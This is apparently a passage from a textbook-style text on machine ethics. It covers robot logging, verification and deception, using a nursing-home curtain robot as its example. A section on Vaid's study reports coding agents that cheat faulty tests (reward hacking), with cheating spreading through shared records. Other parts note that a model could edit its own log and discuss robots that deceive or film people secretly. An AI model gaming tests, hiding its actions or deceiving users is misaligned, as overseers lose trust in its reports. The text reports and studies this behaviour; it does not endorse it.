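Even a perfect chain cannot show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If the software writes "user undressed" every time the motor jams, the chain will preserve that false entry. It also cannot reveal what the recorder never stored. The draft's own sample log has an entry with the wrong time, presumably because of a copying slip. A command to start the robot appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is marked 08:40:27, the same time as an earlier command to halt. A chain would prove that the entry had always been in that place with that wrong time.

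### What a trained system's log contains

The curtain rule depends on two facts, so a log of both is enough to reproduce the decision and the reason for it. If a large language model controlled the robot instead, a typical log would hold the model's inputs, such as the resident's words, the camera images and the operator's instructions. It would also hold the model's outputs, any reasoning it wrote before answering, and its tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to move the curtains.

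The tool calls are the most dependable part of the log, because the surrounding software can record them without relying on the model's account. If the log is complete and contains no call to the curtain controller, the model did not try to open the curtains. The written reasoning is easier to read but weaker evidence, because it may omit the factors that produced the decision. Some AI companies give their customers only a summary of this reasoning, in which case the nursing home cannot log the original.

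Such a log leaves out the computation between input and output, which consists of an enormous quantity of numbers for each answer. A developer who has the exact model version, the inputs and the random choices can usually recalculate most of these numbers. If the log omits the model version, even the developer may be unable to reproduce the refusal. An investigator who had all the numbers would still face a research problem, because they are no easier to match to a norm than the model's learned connections are.

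An investigator can still test the model from outside, for example by repeating the logged request a hundred times with a dressed resident in the image. If the model nearly always opens the curtains, clothing probably made the difference on Tuesday too. This test estimates how the model tends to behave, whereas the same test on the curtain program gives a definite answer.

A model that can run commands on a computer may also be able to edit its own log. As with the one-way connection in the black box, a good solution is to have separate software write the log to a place the model cannot reach.

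### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 does not require a record of the system's reasons, so it is narrower than IEEE's recommendation. A log of inputs, outputs and times might satisfy the article.

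The duty does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, which the law firm Cooley sets out in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes have applied to new systems since August 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems were due at the same time, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

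If a care robot counts as machinery, the 2026 amendments exempt it from most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements cover only high-risk AI, which usually means AI that serves a safety function, so they may not cover a refusal to open curtains, which protects privacy. However, Annex III also lists emotion recognition. If the robot applies its exception for distressed users by listening for distress in a resident's voice, it may therefore fall under Article 12 from December 2027.

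Older robots may be exempt from this duty. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The manufacturer must protect these records against manipulation. The main use of the records is to establish whether the person or the system was driving. A separate recorder under UN Regulation No. 160 stores data such as speed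 and braking for the five seconds before a crash. Neither regulation requires a record of why the system chose a manoeuvre.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

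The car's excellent record included video of the dragging, and engineers later used the data to establish that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company met with regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to play the video and let regulators see the dragging for themselves. A poor internet connection interfered with the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road safety agency and showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging began.

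California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

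A hash chain would have made no difference, because nobody altered the data. The regulators needed the whole record and someone to point out what was in it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues had warned that a family without a record depends on the manufacturer's goodwill, and the Cruise case shows that the public can depend on that goodwill even when a record exists. Robohub, a robotics website, describes a better arrangement in an account of an imagined accident, where independent investigators have unlimited access to a driverless car's logs in a standard format. IEEE 7001, a later standard on transparency, treats accident investigators as an audience with needs of their own. The amended AI Act goes some way towards giving investigators such access for the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. The office can order a company to preserve data and give access to its systems, and can fine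 it for incomplete or misleading answers.

### Recording people at home

The recorder in the nursing home would take a picture every ten seconds. On Tuesday morning, it stored an image of the undressed resident whom the curtain rule was meant to shield. The sound clips may include conversations with a doctor or a daughter, and the log in Rose's case also records the location of everyone in her flat. Carers and visitors appear in such a log whether or not they agreed to it. The EU's data protection law still applies to these data alongside the AI Act.

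The simplest remedy is to store the conclusion "undressed" and discard the image. An investigator could then check whether the robot followed its rule, but not whether the conclusion was correct. The same problem arises with speech. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues want the recorder to keep both the raw sound and the words the robot recognised, because an investigator needs both to discover that the robot misheard. The Next Web (2022) gives the example of a robot that may have missed a call for help over a loud fan.

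A reasonable compromise would be to keep images and sound for a few days and the decisions for much longer. If someone reports an incident, the home would preserve everything from that period. The recorder could also encrypt the images and leave the key with someone outside the home. If a hash chain contains only the fingerprint of each image, the home can delete the image without breaking the chain. If a copy turns up in a court case, the court can use the fingerprint to check whether it is genuine.

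The home must also decide who may read the log and for what purpose. In aviation, investigators may use the information from a major accident inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish individuals, so that staff speak openly. A care robot's log would be tempting to use for other purposes, such as checking how long a carer spent in each room. Residents also have reason to worry, because a list of the mornings when they sounded highly distressed amounts to a medical record. The curtain robot can do its job without keeping that list for years, and the home should tell residents how long it keeps the list.

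## Verifying that decisions match the norms

An inspector may ask whether the care robot always keeps the curtains shut for a calm, undressed resident, even at night when nobody is watching. The inspector can't tell from a log, which covers only past decisions. To say anything about future decisions, engineers have to separate verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, while validation means checking whether the specification describes what people actually want.

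A proof can show only that a program's decisions match its norms. If an engineer proves that the curtain program follows its three conditionals in every situation, the proof guarantees that the robot will always refuse a resident who calmly says "I know, and I don't mind", because the rule has no exception for this resident.

### Model checking with four states

The most popular method of formal verification is model checking. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes down a property that should hold. A program then checks every possible path through the states for violations of that property.

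A very small model of the curtain robot might record only whether the resident is dressed and whether the curtains are open, leaving out the resident's distress.

| State | Resident | Curtains | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dressed | Shut | Resident asks and robot opens curtains (to B); resident undresses (to C) |
| B | Dressed | Open | Resident asks and robot shuts curtains (to A); resident undresses (to D) |
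| C | Undressed | Shut | Resident asks and robot refuses (stays in C); resident dresses (to A) |
| D | Undressed | Open | Resident asks and robot shuts curtains (to C); resident dresses (to B) |

One property to check is that the robot never opens the curtains while the resident is undressed. The checker starts in state A, reaches B and C from there, and then reaches D from B. The robot opens the curtains only in the step from A to B, and the resident is dressed in state A, so the property holds.

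Logicians write the property "the resident is never undressed with the curtains open" as □¬(undressed ∧ open), where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". This property fails, and the checker returns the counterexample path A, B, D, in which the resident asks for open curtains and then undresses. The robot follows its rule throughout, but anyone passing the window can see the resident.

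An engineer could have the robot shut the curtains as soon as the resident starts to undress. State B would then lead to C instead of D, the checker could no longer reach D, and both properties would hold. Real curtains take a few seconds to close, but the model has no state for half-closed curtains, so the proof does not cover those seconds.

Model checking covers every state in the model, but each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so twenty facts can produce more than a million. Engineers therefore often check only the component that makes the decisions. Dennis's 2023 lecture *Verifiable Machine Ethics* gives the example of a vehicle that may believe there is an obstacle and may believe there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations and confirms that the vehicle tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. It cannot confirm that the belief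 is true or that the brakes work.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied model checking to an agent (a decision-making program) for unmanned aircraft. People expect a human pilot to break the rules of the air if that is the only way to save lives, and they wanted evidence that a machine would break the rules only when it had no better option. They built a prototype for *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and developed the method further in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

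In normal flight, the agent uses plans that its designers have verified against the rules of the air. If none applies, or if the agent has tried one and it failed, the agent asks a separate planner for new plans. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the agent compares the plans using its ethical policy, a ranking of principles that allows ties. The general principles are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The policy ranks harm to people as the most serious.

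Designers have to specify what these principles require in each phase of flight. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air.

Each concrete principle has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which they violate different numbers of principles, and prefers the plan that violates fewer at that rank. If the plans violate the same number at every rank, they are equally ethical.

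In one of the cases, which the researchers developed with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | What the plan violates or risks, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
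| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst choice because it is the only one with a violation of rank 5. The road and the field with power lines each have one violation of rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. The agent doesn't need to compare the lower ranks.

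In another case, the brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2). Turning right risks the aircraft (1) and a member of staff on foot (3), and going straight risks a collision with a manned aircraft (4). The agent turns left. If it could not, it would turn right under the same rule, towards the member of staff.

That may be right if the other aircraft is full of passengers. But the agent would make the same choice even if it were almost certain to hit the person and very unlikely to hit the other aircraft, because the policy records only whether a plan risks a violation, not how likely or how bad the outcome is.

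The researchers ran the model checker on a third case, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base. An emergency landing would be worse under the policy because it would add further violations to the risk of a collision. The checker explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing, with the intruder able to appear or disappear at any time. For each principle φ, it proved a property of the form

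□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(φ or anything at least as serious)),

where B means "the agent believes". In words, the agent violates a principle only if it believes that every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each of the four proofs took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) gives a time of four days for four properties, apparently for the later version. Dennis's lecture describes broader checks, such as trying every combination of violated principles, which may explain the difference.

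The 2016 paper claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooks the people in a field, the agent may land there without contradicting the proof.

The proof also doesn't show whether the ranking is right, as an error in the earlier paper illustrates. Its printed code for the brake failure reverses the ranks, with 4 for damaging the aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's rule, this policy would send the aircraft straight at the other plane, and a model checker would confirm that the agent had followed its policy. The error was probably only in the printed listing, since the prototype turned left.

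### A robot that steps in front of people

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) moved from hypothetical aircraft to a working robot. They added an ethical layer between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that moves the robot. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each task, and a decision module compares the predictions with the norms. If every proposed task would leave a person in danger, a planner adds new tasks, such as walking into the person's path. A version of the ethical black box records the process.

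The norms were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, obey orders second and protect itself third. Bremner and colleagues chose them as a familiar test case and did not recommend them for real robots.

They tested the layer with two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one "dangerous" object. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the other robot stepped into its path, and the "human" stopped. The robot did this even after being ordered to go somewhere else, and carried out the order afterwards. It also went to the dangerous object when the "human" was safe and ordered it to go there.

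The researchers then proved one property of the decision module for each law, for example that the robot chooses a task that endangers the human only if the alternative is at least as dangerous. With two tasks to compare, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, they stopped the checker after a week. They then excluded inconsistent comparisons, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. After that, each proof took 64 to 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states.

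The exclusion is reasonable because real distances cannot form such a circle, as Bremner and colleagues argue informally in a supplement. However, in the trials where the robot protected the "human", it compared five tasks, two from its controller and three from the planner. The result probably extends to five tasks under the same consistency assumption, but the checker did not show this.

The proofs also depend on information from outside the decision module. Four cameras around the arena tracked the robots and the objects, so the robot did not have to recognise anything with its own sensors. The simulation assumed that a human walks in a straight line to an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. The objects never moved, and the dangerous one was specified in advance. Nursing home residents are less predictable than the simulated human.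 Even in the arena, the simulation's predicted walking times were inaccurate, and the robot sometimes met the "human" from the side. The robot arrived in time because it recalculated its plan about once a second.

The decision module receives the statement "task 1 leaves the human safer than task 2" as an input. Other code calculates whether it is true, and the model checker tries both possibilities without checking that calculation. The paper's definition of this comparison is reversed. Read literally, it counts the task that leaves the human closer to danger as the safer one. The robot's behaviour suggests that the code was correct, but if it had contained the same mistake, the robot would have preferred the more dangerous tasks and all three proofs would still have succeeded.

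Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They claim only that it acts for the right reasons, given its information. They suggest adding a monitor that checks the assumptions while the robot runs and reacts when one fails.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Designers who write ethical rules explicitly can ask stakeholders to approve them, but further verification is still necessary. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use an example from their own work to show why.

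The designers programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10.

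Then a fire breaks out at night, and people need the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights and evacuating would have a total value of +9. But the lights have a negative value and are the means of getting people to safety, so the principle forbids the plan. Evacuating in the dark would not get anyone out, so the home does nothing.

The program applied the principle correctly, and each number looked sensible. The designers had not noticed how the numbers and the principle would interact, and at first they couldn't agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then have no negative value, and the evacuation could go ahead.

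Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as in the aircraft proofs, and that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios, for instance that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night. They compare the scenario checks to validation. Such checks would catch this fault only if someone thought of the scenario. If a system learns its users' preferences as explicit rules, Dennis and Fisher suggest that it keep rechecking itself against standard scenarios and report any preference that seems to conflict with ordinary ethics.

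Later work addresses some of the gaps in the aircraft policy. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with planning under uncertainty. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development and describes Ghosh and Smith's work on checking an unmanned aircraft's actions as its surroundings change.

Scenario checks need someone to supply the right answer, and in an ethical Turing test that person is an ethicist. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes scoring the test by comparing the machine's preferred action in a dilemma with the ethicist's choice. According to Charisi and colleagues, the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's, and the old objections to the original Turing test also apply. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), argue for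 accountable design instead.

A machine can give the ethicist's answer for a bad reason, as the curtain robot would if it left the curtains closed only because its motor had jammed. The result also depends on the ethicist, since one who gives great weight to autonomy might open the curtains for the undressed resident. The test is useful for finding choices that nearly everyone would reject, but a pass is weak evidence of good moral judgement.

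### What 3,000 clean tests show

Most trained systems contain no written norms that a proof could use, so engineers test them on examples. A test can reveal a violation, but if a series of tests finds none, engineers can only estimate an upper limit on how often violations occur.

Suppose a trained robot breaks the curtain rule in a fraction *p* of situations. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

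(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

An engineer who sees no violation in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. After *n* tests without a violation, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million such tests. A single violation in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

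Even 0.1% can be too high. A system that handles a million requests a day could violate the norm a thousand times a day and still be likely enough to pass. The calculation also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet:

- The tests must be independent. If 3,000 prompts are rewordings of ten situations and the robot reacts to each situation in the same way every time, the engineer really has ten tests, and the limit is about 26%.
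- The tests must resemble actual use. Daytime tests say little about a dark bedroom, and a random sample says little about a user who deliberately searches for a failure.
- The judge must recognise violations. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.
- The system must stay the same. After retraining or an adjustment to the distress detector, the old tests no longer support the claim.

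An engineer can fully verify the curtain program by testing every combination of "dressed" and "distressed", but a language model accepts far too many different inputs to test them all.

### Whether language models follow their published norms

Researchers have tested language models against the norm documents that their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the modest requirement that a company's model should follow the company's own document, at least as judged by the company's own model.

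One study divided behavior guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to generate prompts testing each one. It kept twenty prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and ran them on 16 models from six companies. When each company's model judged its own answers, Anthropic's followed its guidelines in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Google's guidelines were a set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, which may partly explain its lower score.

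These percentages are not violation rates in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers. They also checked only a small sample by hand, and the models are now old.

Some of the failures came from the norms. In its document, OpenAI told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths for someone whose heart has stopped), and the judges marked them as non-compliant because the instructions were too specific. The models broke the written rule but did what OpenAI presumably wanted, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with the wording than with the models.

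In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values, for a total of more than 410,000 scenarios.

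Twelve models answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published norms. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

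| Result | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divided the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If all five models give very different answers and the judges accept none of them, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. Zhang and colleagues read examples of cases where all five models failed and found principles that contradict one another and passages open to several interpretations. The models might also share a weakness, so a joint failure is a good reason to reread the norms but does not prove that the norms are at fault.

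The judges agreed only moderately, with any two giving the same verdict in about 70% of cases. A method with this much disagreement can compare models or find badly written rules, but it cannot support a claim that a model breaks its norms less than once in a thousand requests.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking a document for contradictions before using it to train or test a model. It also notes that outsiders don't know which version of OpenAI's document a given model was trained on, so a model may fail a test only because the norm has since changed. According to the paper, OpenAI has since released its own test prompts and evaluation method, which should make results easier to compare.

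### Agents that see one another's work

All these tests question one model at a time. Companies increasingly use groups of agents that read and build on one another's work, and an agent may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

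Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the fault, while a cheating agent made the test pass anyway.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

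| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The instructions probably explain the 44%. Agents in teams were usually told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so part of the difference between lone agents and teams comes from the instructions. The instructions do not explain the rise from 44% to 96%, because only the record changed.

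Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating afterward. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

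The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The study shows that a model's low violation rate in tests of single agents may be a poor predictor of its rate in a group. If a nursing home's robots share a record of how they handled earlier requests, the tests should therefore include that record, with some bad decisions in it. The study doesn't show that a care robot would copy another robot that had started opening curtains, because every task was a programming problem. Most of the experiments also used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

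### Cheaper proofs

In 2017, Charisi and colleagues thought that fully formal verification was probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems, because parts of such systems do not reason with symbols and the proofs would be too large to be practical. They still expected engineers to prove useful things about core components and a system's outputs.

The practical obstacle has since become smaller, because language models can now do much of the expert work of finding a proof, the part that used to take the most effort.

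A separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A proof can also cover cases that a model checker would have to list one by one. For example, it could show that Bremner and colleagues' decision module picks the best task however many there are, whereas their model checker had difficulty with three.

Such proofs can still cover only what someone can specify. Engineers can ask for a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error, because they broadly agree on what a memory error is and can define it exactly. They have no such definition of "undressed" in terms of camera pixels, or of "highly distressed" in terms of sound, so the other obstacle Charisi and colleagues named remains.

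For the curtain robot, an engineer could now prove with little effort that the rule's code is correct and that no command reaches the curtain motor without passing through the ethical governor. This is worth doing, and it would make IEEE's demand for mathematical verifiability achievable for that part of the robot. The trained vision system would still need tests. The residents, their families and the staff should decide whether severe distress outweighs privacy, because a proof can only assume their answer.

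## Non-deception and honest design

Even if an engineer has proved that the robot applies the curtain rule correctly, it can still mislead people. It might refuse as it should and then lie about the reason, or give the true reason in such a tender voice that a visitor thinks it feels embarrassed for the resident. Non-deception rules out both the lie and the misleading voice, while honest design deals only with what people infer from the voice and whether they are right.

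### What a robot's appearance suggests

Honest design can be reduced to simple rules. A robot should have ears only if it can hear and eyes only if it can see, and it should display an emotion only if it has a corresponding internal state. The first edition of IEEE's document uses the emotion case as its example.

The rules about ears and eyes are sensible, since a resident who sees two painted eyes may assume that the robot will notice a fall. But "ears only if it hears" still allows a robot without ears to have a hidden microphone, which misleads the people talking in front of it. Designers also need the converse rule, that if a robot can hear, people nearby should be able to tell.

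Even both rules together may be too weak, because people expect a robot with human features to have human limits. They assume that something with eyes can't see in the dark. The curtain robot must also detect at night whether the resident is dressed, so its designers might put an infrared camera behind its eyes. The robot would satisfy both rules, since it would have eyes and could see, but a resident might still undress in front of it with the lights off, thinking this was private. A plain label on the camera would be more honest than a realistic face.

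### Three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. The examples here are from the nursing home.

| Kind | What the robot misrepresents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Something in the world | It says that the curtain rail is broken |
| Superficial state deception | A capacity or state that it lacks | It sighs as if embarrassed |
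| Hidden state deception | A capacity or state that it has | It looks away while a concealed camera records |

Danaher defines robotic deception as using a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of such signals and serves some further end. That end may be the robot's own goal or that of someone behind it, such as the manufacturer, so he recommends always asking whose motives the signals serve.

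Danaher thinks the first kind raises no special problem, because the rules for human liars apply to robots as well. He argues that the second kind is usually not deception. People cannot observe one another's feelings, so even a spouse has to judge love by behaviour. Other evidence, such as what someone is made of, does not override behaviour. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently behaves in all the ways people expect of someone who cares, they are justified in treating its care as genuine. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, and leaves open what feelings are.

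The view still allows for mistakes. Someone who suspects that a robot's eyes are only painted on can ask it to describe what they are wearing. If a robot claims to feel affection but works against its user's interests, its behaviour is inconsistent and the user should doubt the affection.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A robot that makes coffee in a café has only a thin relation with its customers. But companies market care robots and companions as friends or carers, so he argues that they must accept the duties of those roles. If such a robot secretly films its user for the manufacturer, it wrongs her more than an ordinary security camera would.

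Danaher adds that this argument works only if robot friendship can be genuine, since otherwise there would be no thick relation to betray. This condition seems too strong. A woman whose fiancé turns out to be a swindler has been betrayed, even though he never loved her. He betrayed her by inviting her trust and using it against her, and a company can do the same with a robot that feels nothing. People who reject ethical behaviourism can therefore still accept Danaher's verdict on hidden cameras.

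### Whether displayed feelings deceive

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, objects that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a displayed state is genuine. He imagines a person, B, who behaves lovingly in every way but does not want to marry A. A concludes that B's love is not real. B then behaves the same way towards C, who does not doubt that B's love is real. A and C have the same evidence but disagree about what best explains it. One of them may be wrong, but they cannot find out which by listing more of B's behaviour without interpreting it.

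The objection is stronger for language models than for the robots Danaher had in mind. When a person says "I was worried about you", worry is usually the best explanation. A language model has learned from human writing, in which worried people say such things, and it could produce the sentence for that reason alone. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of worry, even if it is consistent.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require intention. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. A viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, though no one planned the resemblance. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. Similarly, Paro, a furry robot seal used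 in therapy, deceives a resident who thinks it cares about her, whatever its makers intended.

This argument assumes that the belief is false. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that robots are not sentient now and will not be in the foreseeable future, while Danaher thinks that behaviour could justify believing otherwise. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how to recognise a mind. If Sharkey and Sharkey are right about present robots, a robot's apparent tenderness can deceive people even if nobody meant it to.

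They judge such deception by its effects and don't conclude that all of it is wrong. Some effects may be good, since there is evidence that robot pets can improve the well-being of vulnerable users. But a family may visit less often if they think the robot keeps their mother company. Staff may also trust a robot with decisions it isn't competent to make. A robot minding a child, for example, may not be able to tell whether the child wants scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster. The evidence for long-term harm is thin. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge this in the case of children, since it would be unethical to test for harm by leaving them with only robots for company.

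Knowing that a robot is a machine does not fully protect people from these effects. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes "partial deception", in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still respond to it emotionally, for instance by hesitating to hurt it.

### How people judge the three kinds

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues tested Danaher's categories on 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three stories. In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but her care robot says he will be home soon. In the second, a robot helping to carry a couch in a shop complains that it will be "really sore tomorrow", and a worried colleague tells it to stop. In the third, a cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest.

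| Story | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | +23 | 62 | 55% |
| Complaint about soreness | −39 | 60 | 55% |
| Secret filming | −75 | 78 | 73% |

People agreed with Danaher that hidden state deception is the worst. They also separated whether something is deceptive from whether it is wrong, since they found the lie and the complaint about equally deceptive but on average approved only of the lie.

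Danaher thinks that displays of this kind are usually not deceptive, but his test requires a display to fit the rest of the robot's behaviour. The complaint in the story fails that test because the robot will not limp or ask for a rest the next day. The complaint is therefore less of a problem for his view than it seems. A robot that acted as if it were sore in every respect would be a better challenge to it.

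The study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. For example, the lie protects Maria's feelings, while the filming mainly seems to serve the owner of the house. If the lie had tricked Maria into changing her will, people would presumably have strongly disapproved of it. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of the motive.

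The results were clearer on whom people hold responsible. In the filming story, 111 of 161 people said that the owner or manager of the house was being deceptive too. In the other two stories, at least three quarters of people named only the robot, although a robot that lies to Maria does so because somebody built it that way. IEEE usefully corrects this oversight by making designers responsible for honest design.

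### When a robot may deceive

The fourth of the Principles of Robotics published by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) forbids designing robots in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be made transparent". The ban covers only deception that exploits someone, so it may not apply to the lie told to Maria. The transparency requirement is broader, but it covers only the robot's machine nature, so a robot could tell Maria that it is a machine and still lie to her that her husband will be home soon.

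In *Robot Lies in Health Care*, Matthias (2015) proposes four conditions under which a care robot may deceive a patient. The deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, cause no harm, and be transparent. A deception can be transparent if the patient is able to find out about it, or if the family and staff know.

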